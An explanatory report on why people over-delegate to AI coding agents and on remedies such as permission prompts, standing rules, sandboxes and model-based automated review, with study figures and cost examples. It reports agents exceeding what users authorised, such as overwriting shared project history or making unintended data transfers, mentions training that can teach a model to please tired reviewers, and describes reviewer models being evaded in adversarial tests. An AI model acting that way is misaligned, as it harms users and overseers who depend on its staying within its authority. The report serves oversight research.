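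Research with modern AI has focused more on a tool's quality than on its consistency. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, cites a 2022 finding by Dell'Acqua that workers often put in less effort as AI tools improve, which researchers sometimes call "falling asleep at the wheel". The finding supports the general worry about good automation, but it does not repeat the comparison between steady and varying reliability. It also fits poorly with the flight simulation, where the level of reliability made no clear difference.

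### How people react to visible errors

Research on forecasting gives another reason to doubt that erratic success makes people delegate more. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

In the first of the five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Before the main task, some saw 15 of the model's predictions along with the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Those who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had done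 neither and 2.49 among those who had only seen the model's predictions.

The effect persisted in a task where the model's advantage was much larger. People predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this study with 410 people, then repeated it with 1,036, partly because some similar studies had given weaker results. The larger study confirmed the effect. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

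Applied to agents, algorithm aversion predicts that visible failures make users take work back, the opposite of what the reward explanation needs.

The effect is probably weaker with agents. The participants had to choose one forecaster for every round of the main task and could not correct the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Agent users have much more control than that, since they can interrupt the agent, send the work back or edit it themselves. It was also easy for participants to give up on the model, because making a prediction by hand takes very little time, whereas someone who gives up on a coding agent may have to write the whole feature.

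Later evidence on algorithm aversion is mixed. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, and varied whether they knew the source was a human economist or an AI chatbot. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Antoniou's review describes early studies that mostly found aversion, later ones with mixed or null results, and some in which people preferred algorithms. But the experiment tested for a general bias against AI, not for how people react to seeing an AI make mistakes, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main finding of Dietvorst and colleagues.

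The delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues comes closer, because participants saw after every trial whether the AI had been right. They changed their beliefs too little, whereas algorithm aversion would suggest that they change them too much. Biswas and colleagues also cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Whether people overreact to an error may therefore depend on the task and their alternatives. None of these results suggests that failures by themselves make people trust a system more.

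One finding in this literature supports the reward explanation a little. Antoniou describes work by Dietvorst and Bharti, who found that people become less sensitive to errors as they grow, so the step from no error to a small one matters more than the step from a large error to a larger one. Suppose one agent always leaves four bugs in a program, while another leaves none half the time and ten the other half. The second is worse on average, with five bugs. But if a user's annoyance grows with the square root of the number of bugs, it is 2 each time with the first agent and averages about 1.6 with the second. The user would prefer the erratic agent for its chance of a perfect result. This could make unpredictable success attractive without any conditioning, but it would only explain which agent people choose, not which permissions they give it.

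### What the field evidence favours

Anthropic attributes the gradual rise in auto-approve among experienced users to a steady build-up of trust. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits users turning off approval prompts for relief from them. Each user might do this suddenly, and the average would still rise smoothly because users would switch at different times. The rise could also come from a change in which users stay. Logs of individual users would be more useful, because they could show whether people tend to switch after an unusually large number of prompts, after a long run without harm, or just before a release date.

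The fall in refusals of planted commands after 50 prompts favours approval fatigue, though people who click quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner. This evidence concerns attention, and people who stop reading prompts may never change their settings. Anthropic reports a more direct link between fatigue and settings, saying that one of its customers, the software company Gusto, adopted automated review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Relief predicts this, but it is one customer's story in an announcement promoting automated review, and the engineers may also have been in a hurry.

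How users avoid permission prompts could also indicate why they delegate. Anthropic explains that a sandbox needs configuration for each new capability, whereas a single option turns off all the prompts. A user motivated mainly by justified trust has reason to match the method to the risk, while one who only wants the interruptions to stop will tend to choose the easier method, which is usually more dangerous.

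Relief can explain excessive delegation only if supervising agents is hard work, and for many people it is. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. But 72% also said that agents had made coding more enjoyable. Enjoyment fits positive reinforcement, though it doesn't show that unpredictability plays a part, because people can also enjoy a tool that works every time.

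The survey also found that the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. One would expect the reverse if people matched their care to the stakes. These developers may have had better tests or tighter sandboxes, so the finding doesn't prove over-delegation, but it makes it harder to assume that looser approval reflects justified trust.

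The code-review data in *Habituation at the Gate* fit either growing trust or growing habit, and they can't rule out that the code improved. They offer little support for the version of the pressure explanation in which a growing backlog pushes reviewers to approve. If that were happening, pull requests that had waited longer should have received more approvals, but the average correlation between waiting time and approval was only 0.08, which could easily be chance. About 52% of reviewers became more approving over time, but 28% became less so, and any single explanation has to account for both groups.

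Pressure is a better explanation for the token leaderboards, but those reports cover how much people use the tools, not which permissions they grant. Pressure could affect permissions too. According to Anthropic's announcement, Team and Enterprise customers who adopted automated review produced about 25% more pull requests. The adopters may already have been more productive, but a manager who counts pull requests still gives everyone else a reason to copy their settings.

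The change to automated review in August 2026 is the clearest case for studying the effect of defaults. Anthropic left defaults set by administrators alone and offered some users who had chosen their own default a one-time prompt to switch. New sessions for people who had never chosen a default moved to the new mode automatically. A jump in that group on that date would favour defaults as the explanation, while a slow rise among people who had to opt in would need a different one.

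The best field evidence for intermittent reward is still the personal accounts of people who could not stop prompting, and these accounts are mostly about long hours. None of the field findings links looser permissions to erratic success. A maker could look for such a link by comparing users who see the same number of permission prompts but whose requests succeed at different rates. The result would be hard to interpret, because users with a low success rate may be attempting harder work.

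### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of the experiments described here varied the schedule of an agent's successes and then measured which permissions people granted. The flight simulation varied reliability but measured detection, while Biswas and colleagues measured delegation but kept the AI's accuracy fixed within each task. The idea that reward leads people to loosen permissions therefore rests on an analogy, though it could be tested directly.

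Researchers could recruit programmers and give each one 20 small tasks to do with a scripted agent that succeeds on exactly 10. For half the participants, successes and failures would alternate, so anyone paying attention could soon predict the next result. For the other half, the order would be random. Everyone would have the same number of successes and wait equally long for each result.

The researchers would also vary the number of permission prompts, independently of the order of results. All participants would see the same ten prompts for consequential actions, such as deleting a folder. Those assigned to many prompts would also approve 60 harmless actions, such as reading a file. A test of relief needs prompts like these extra ones, which would annoy participants without adding protection.

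The outcome is whether people turn on auto-approve. It would be off at the start and become available to everyone after ten tasks, and one click would turn it on or off. Since people give extra weight to recent events, the last two results before that point should be the same for everyone, for example a failure followed by a success.

The design also has to keep the other explanations out:

- **Justified trust:** The agent attempts the same few harmful actions at the same points in every group, so the warranted level of autonomy is identical. Participants lose part of a bonus if a harmful action goes ahead, which gives them a reason to keep the prompts.
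- **Pressure:** Researchers pay people by the hour and set no deadline.
- **Defaults and who stays:** Everyone begins with the same setting, and chance decides who goes into which group. The analysis includes people who quit early, because cautious participants might leave one group more often than another.

These invented figures show the share of participants who would turn on auto-approve if a given account were right.

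| Account | Predictable, few prompts | Predictable, many prompts | Unpredictable, few prompts | Unpredictable, many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief alone | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Intermittent reward alone | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Reward makes frequent prompts harder to bear | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Unpredictability makes people more watchful | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, researchers need about 300 people on each side of a comparison. Every participant counts in both comparisons, predictable against unpredictable and few prompts against many, so about 600 people, with 150 in each of the four groups, would be enough to test the first two accounts.

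Testing the third account, that unpredictability matters only when prompts are frequent, would take a much larger study. The rise would appear in only one of the four groups, so detecting it with the same power would take about 2,200 people. This account is still worth testing because it is probably the most plausible version of the claim that these products work like gambling. Someone eager for the next result has little reason to change a setting until the prompts get in the way.

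A null result would need careful wording. If a study of 600 people found no difference between predictable and unpredictable success, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about seven percentage points either side of zero. That would rule out a large effect of reward but not a modest one, which could matter across millions of users.

The same study could test whether unpredictability sustains use. At the end, the researchers could offer participants more tasks without pay and count how many they accept. If people in the unpredictable groups accepted more tasks but were no more likely to turn on auto-approve, the result would support critics' claim that erratic success keeps people prompting, but count against their claim that it leads people to loosen an agent's permissions.

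One session can't reproduce months of habit, and people may treat a scripted agent differently from one working on their own project. A maker could extend half of the experiment to real users by randomly varying, with their consent, the number of prompts they see for harmless actions and tracking their settings for several months. The test of unpredictability would have to stay in the laboratory because making a customer's agent fail at random would be wrong.

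## Choosing a remedy

A remedy that suits one cause of over-delegation can be useless against another. Fewer permission prompts should help people who approve without reading because they get so many requests, but they do little for someone whose manager counts output. Remedies also change different terms in the decision rule that review is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c. A clearer prompt raises the detection rate d, a backup lowers the loss L, and automated review lowers the effort c.

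| Remedy | Detection of harmful actions | Burden on the user | Agent's autonomy | Cause it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer but better prompts | Higher if the prompt shows what matters | Fewer prompts, but each takes longer | Higher for routine work | Relief from prompts |
| Standing rules | Certain for actions that a "never" rule covers | Setup, then fewer prompts | Depends on the rules | Relief from prompts |
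| Restricted environment | No change, but it limits the damage | Setup and upkeep | High inside, low outside | Any cause |
| Automated review | High for obvious dangers, doubtful for ambiguous ones | Very low | Much higher | Relief from prompts |
| Deliberate friction | Probably higher | Higher | Lower | Approval out of habit |
| Limits on sessions | Possibly higher, if rest restores attention | Interrupted work | Little change | Intermittent reward |
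| Changes to staffing and targets | Higher if reviewers have time and no stake in approving | Mostly on the employer | Little change | Pressure of work |

Users who loosened an agent's permissions because they had good reason to trust it don't need a remedy. If a default setting loosened the permissions, the maker or an administrator can tighten that setting.

### Better prompts

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that asks users to confirm only actions that matter. Agents can read anything relevant and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. They have to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because doing so could change their own permission settings. They also have to ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Only the full autonomy setting removes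 that prompt.

Reducing the number of prompts may not make people more attentive. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, a model screened the assistant's 18 actions for one group of 44 people. It allowed eight and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. This group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, compared with 59.6% for the people who had to review all 18. The difference could be chance, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show how fewer prompts would affect people over a working day.

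The content of a prompt seems to matter more. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 45% with a conventional prompt to 76% with one that explained the cumulative consequences. In the invoice example, the fullest display showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. It also quoted the user's original restriction but left the reviewer to decide whether the action broke it.

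Because the consequence display gave users more to read, the median decision took 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt. At $90 an hour, the extra time costs 42 cents. In the worked example, where an unreviewed action has an expected loss of $2.50, the display's higher detection rate would prevent another 77 cents of loss. The display is therefore worth its cost for consequential actions but not for an edit that anyone can undo.

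Whether it helps to organize the same facts around their consequences is much less certain. People who saw the consequence display approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests, after adjustment, than people who saw a complete log of the agent's steps, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The consequence group decided about five seconds faster. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the two groups did equally badly, each approving seven of 30 unsafe requests.

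The display also depends on software that traces where data came from. In a separate test, this software detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might trust a confident but incorrect summary, but did not test whether reviewers would notice one.

### Reviewing the plan together

Concentrating decisions in the plan is another way to have users make fewer but better ones. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tested an editor in which developers and coding agents revise a plan together. The plan lists the agent's assumptions and the evidence for them, marks important design choices, and ends each stage with a check. Developers can comment on individual lines, reject an assumption or add their own checks.

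Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help. Developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint and six times with the built-in plan mode. Of the commitments that developers added and researchers could check, agents followed 31 of 33 in Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in built-in plans.

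Better review may not be the only reason for that difference, because Waypoint also gives the agent instructions for carrying out the plan and recording evidence that each check passed. The tasks may also have been too easy to show the full value of planning, since all 32 results passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 that agents produced without a plan.

Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. At $90 an hour, the difference costs almost $15, which is reasonable for a large change but excessive for a small fix.

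Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale), but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed a gain in understanding. Still, a tool that makes people more willing to delegate without helping them understand the work could add to over-delegation. The study did not test whether developers would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

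### Standing rules

With standing rules, users make some decisions before the agent starts work. In Yan's experiment with 113 participants from outside the software industry, 35 set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

People who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than those whose prompts a model had screened, though that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

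Most of the rules (114 of 140) were set to "ask", so users made those decisions when prompted, not in advance. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The many "ask" rules explain why decisions came back to users, but not why users then made worse ones. People who set rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed every action. If the rule-setters had also approved only 40.3%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the people who reviewed every action did. Setting rules may have made people feel already protected. Or the more cautious people may have chosen "never", so that the remaining prompts went to people more inclined to approve. Yan's analysis of these approvals was exploratory and can't distinguish between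 the two explanations.

The "never" rules stopped actions, but people were reluctant to use them. None of the assistant's assigned tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for that information would have blocked two kinds of overreach without interfering with those tasks, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. A blanket rule against deletion would have been harder to accept, since some deletions were part of the job.

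Narrower rules might make these choices easier. Yan suggests that after someone has repeatedly approved messages to the same recipient, the software could propose a rule for that recipient. It would ask the user to confirm the rule, because the repeated approvals may have come from fatigue. Software teams already use some narrow prohibitions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro completely forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it.

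Rules also take time to set up. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who used them spent 129 seconds on permissions, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything. That difference could easily be chance. The time saved should grow if people use the same rules for months, though old rules may no longer suit the work.

### Restricted environments

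Sandboxes, spending limits and backups protect users who aren't paying attention, regardless of what made them careless. They can also remove most of the need for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample from Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

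The usual complaint is that a sandbox blocks too much useful work. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends adjusting the sandbox's boundary when too many harmless actions need approval. A user might give the agent access to one more folder, or allow one test command rather than every command that begins with `python`.

A sandbox can't prevent harm from actions that the job requires. An agent that answers customers has to send messages to people outside the company, and one that maintains a live database has to be able to change it. For these tasks, someone or something still has to judge individual actions.

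### Automated review

Anthropic's auto mode gives most of that judging to a second model. It allows file reads without review because they change nothing, and edits in the project folder because the user can undo them from saved versions. The second model checks most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, against the user's request and a list of prohibited kinds of harm. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops the job if no user is present.

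Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it was extending the mode to most of its other apps. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't make Claude Code bypass permissions, so someone who downloads a project doesn't inherit its author's choice to bypass them.

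#### How well it works

In the planted-command study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and unlike the testers' refusal rate, that figure did not fall as sessions grew longer. When Anthropic compared the decisions on each command, it found that auto mode blocked 800 that a person approved, while people refused only six that auto mode allowed.

These figures suggest that a tired person would add little as a second check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

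An earlier test used 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which Claude had gone beyond what the company's employees wanted. The reviewing model missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

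Users can reduce this problem by saying exactly what the agent may change. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that automated checks are more accurate when the user clearly states the permitted targets. For example, "Delete these three branches on my laptop" gives the reviewing model much more information than "clean up old branches".

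In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Harmful actions are rarer than that. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, 2,000 actions would produce about eight mistaken blocks and at most one correct one. Users who notice that blocks are usually mistaken may start approving whatever the agent asks for after a block. Gusto found that roughly 10% of its recent sessions included a block. Vorwerck's article treats this as evidence that the reviewing model is useful, but one can't tell without knowing how many of those blocks were correct.

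Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

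#### Objections to the evidence

The two percentages cover only flagged sessions, which are not a random sample, so they could mislead if Anthropic's systems flag one mode more readily than the other. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged under manual approval and 3,000 under auto mode. At those percentages, 63 sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode would have been harmful, so auto mode would have done slightly worse overall. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects.

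The testers' 13.6% is a low baseline for human review, because a careful engineer would probably catch far more. Auto mode is therefore a clear improvement for people who would otherwise bypass permissions or click without reading, but not necessarily for people who read what they approve. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

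Anthropic also ran or commissioned most of the tests, and it benefits if customers delegate more. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test with a much worse result. The test used 128 prompts for tasks in deploying and running software. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left something open, such as which systems the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because many of them were file edits that never reach the reviewing model, according to the summary in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

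The 81% and Anthropic's 11% measure different things. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while Ji and colleagues chose unclear cases. They also ran their test in April, before Anthropic strengthened auto mode over the summer. Ordinary work contains both kinds of danger, and nobody has published the proportions. A team can get a more useful figure by testing the current version on requests worded the way its own staff word them.

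*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that, in adversarial tests, auto mode withstood every attack in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned but failed most of the small number of trials that an outside researcher ran.

Another concern is that auto mode increases how much agents do. Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests, and Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. If the difference between 2.4% and 6.3% held for all sessions, total harm would return to its old level only after the number of sessions grew 2.6-fold, which is well above the 25% increase in pull requests.

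Auto mode could lower the risk of each action while encouraging people to give agents riskier jobs. An engineer at Nuro started an agent at ten in the evening and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. Nobody was there to interrupt the agent if something went wrong. A company that adopts auto mode should track which systems its agents change as well as how many actions the reviewing model blocks.

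#### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. It reviews only actions at the sandbox boundary, where Codex would otherwise stop for the user's approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the reviewing model, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped for the user in three. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

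In tests on invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of agent actions that went too far, such as irreversible operations or unintended data transfers. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The 99.1% measures convenience rather than accuracy, because some users may have approved harmful requests without reading them. A reviewer that correctly refused those requests would score lower.

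These results are close to Anthropic's, but they also come from the company that sells the product. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and can't protect against harm an agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one attempt at that exact action, and the reviewing model can still block it. This limit avoids the main fault of "don't ask again", which turns one decision into a permanent rule.

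### Friction, staffing and limits on sessions

Unlike automated review, which makes supervision easier, deliberate friction makes approving harder so that people have to think. Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. They also suggest requiring users to verify a particular fact or choose between several options before an important step.

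Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to change how they organize supervision:

- Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks, and several people share the supervision of long or risky jobs.
- Only people who know the subject well enough to spot an error review the agent's work, and they regularly do some of that work without AI to keep up their skills.
- The person who approves an action isn't someone who benefits from its going ahead.
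- Managers drop output targets that punish careful review.
- A reviewer who misses a planted error takes a break, changes task or gets more training.

Separating the roles and changing the targets are the best remedies for pressure at work, because a developer with a deadline has a reason to approve a risky change however clear the prompt is. These measures are expensive for a small team, though, and someone working alone can't separate the roles. Mitchell and colleagues drew on research into other kinds of automation and did not test the measures on people who supervise agents.

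They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents act instead of returning a page for the user to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The planted-command study offers this reply some support, since testers who had answered more prompts did worse, but it covered single sessions, not months of practice.

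Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but they don't share other critics' expectation that these will solve the problem. They point out that people rarely read explanations and logs closely, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Better explanations and logs also can't make up for shifts that are too long or reviewers who don't understand the work.

The last objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can teach a model to please tired reviewers. Their reply is convincing for high-stakes actions, but reviewing routine work stops being worthwhile long before an agent is perfect. In the worked example, review was no longer worthwhile once fewer than about one action in 18,000 was harmful.

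#### Whether people will accept friction

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Milder measures are more popular but may achieve less. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems such as flattery or overconfidence without interrupting the conversation. After two weeks, participants found it useful and hardly disruptive, and nearly all said they were more aware of possible harms. But they did not clearly change how they used chatbots. The result may not carry over to agents, where a warning can come just before an irreversible action.

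Strong friction can also backfire if people turn off the prompts. If it raised the detection rate from 13.6% to 50% among users who kept the prompts, the average rate would still improve unless more than about 73% of users switched to full auto-approve. If it raised detection only to 20%, the gain would disappear once 32% of users switched. These figures assume that users who switch do equally risky work, but the people in the greatest hurry may well do riskier work. Friction is therefore best kept for a few consequential actions, where it should be hard to turn off.

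#### When to stop

If the problem is approval fatigue, limiting the number of prompts makes more sense than limiting hours. Testers caught far fewer planted commands after 50 prompts, so a team could schedule a break or change reviewers before that point. Whether rest restores attention in this setting is still unknown, but a team could test this by planting commands just before and just after the break.

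Session limits are also the only remedy here aimed at people who can't stop prompting. A limit on failed attempts would fit that problem best. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, another prompt stopped being worthwhile after three failures, so the agent could show the number of failed attempts and suggest doing the task by hand. A daily usage limit may instead encourage more prompting, as it did for the developer who stayed up to use his whole allowance. Sending the user home also doesn't restrict the agent, which can work through the night.

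#### The legal duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring or lending but generally not ordinary coding agents. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, the people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output, and intervene or override it. The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date for many of them, until December 2027 at the latest, so a company should confirm which date applies to its system.

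A permission prompt lets someone intervene, but it doesn't show that they are alert enough to do so. A company that relies on prompts to meet this duty would have a stronger case if it had measured how often its reviewers catch problems.

### Three worked choices

#### Editing a draft

Suppose an agent revises a report in a folder that keeps old versions. If a bad edit wastes $15 of work, as in the earlier example of a file with a saved copy, checking each edit is worthwhile only if more than about one in 54 goes wrong. For most agents, the user should turn off approval prompts for edits in that folder, prevent the agent from writing anywhere else, and read the finished draft. Automated review would add little, and auto mode doesn't check edits of this kind.

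#### Changing a production database

Suppose the agent has to change the structure of a live customer database. It has a 1% chance of getting the change wrong, and a mistake would cost $50,000, so the expected loss is $500.

Automated review is a weak main safeguard here because the user asked for the change. The reviewing model is designed to stop dangerous actions the user didn't authorize, so it may approve an authorized change that contains a mistake. A backup that the agent can't reach would protect the user better. If it cuts the loss to $5,000, the expected loss falls to $50. Adding a careful ten-minute review then costs $15 and, at a 90% detection rate, reduces the expected loss to $5.

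The reviewer should be someone other than the person with the deadline, and should see the exact commands and the result of a trial run on a copy of the database. A standing rule can forbid commands the job doesn't need, such as deleting the whole database. One engineer at Gusto already switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand, according to Vorwerck.

#### Sending customer email

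A backup can't undo a sent email. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. That is a sensible starting point, but checking every message may be more than the task needs.

Suppose an agent drafts 200 replies a day. One in 500 contains another customer's details, and each such mistake costs $2,000, including the harm to that customer. The expected loss is $800 a day. Spending 20 seconds reading each reply costs $100 a day, which is worthwhile. But if all the risk lies in the 20 replies that contain attachments or account details, reading only those costs $10 a day and catches the same mistakes. The review prompt should show the recipient, the attachment and where its data came from.

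The other 180 replies can go out after a delay of a few minutes, during which the user can still cancel them. Yan suggests a similar countdown for reversible actions, and an email is reversible until it leaves the outbox. A company that doesn't yet know which replies are risky should read all 200 for a few weeks and use the mistakes it finds to decide which replies need a person's approval.
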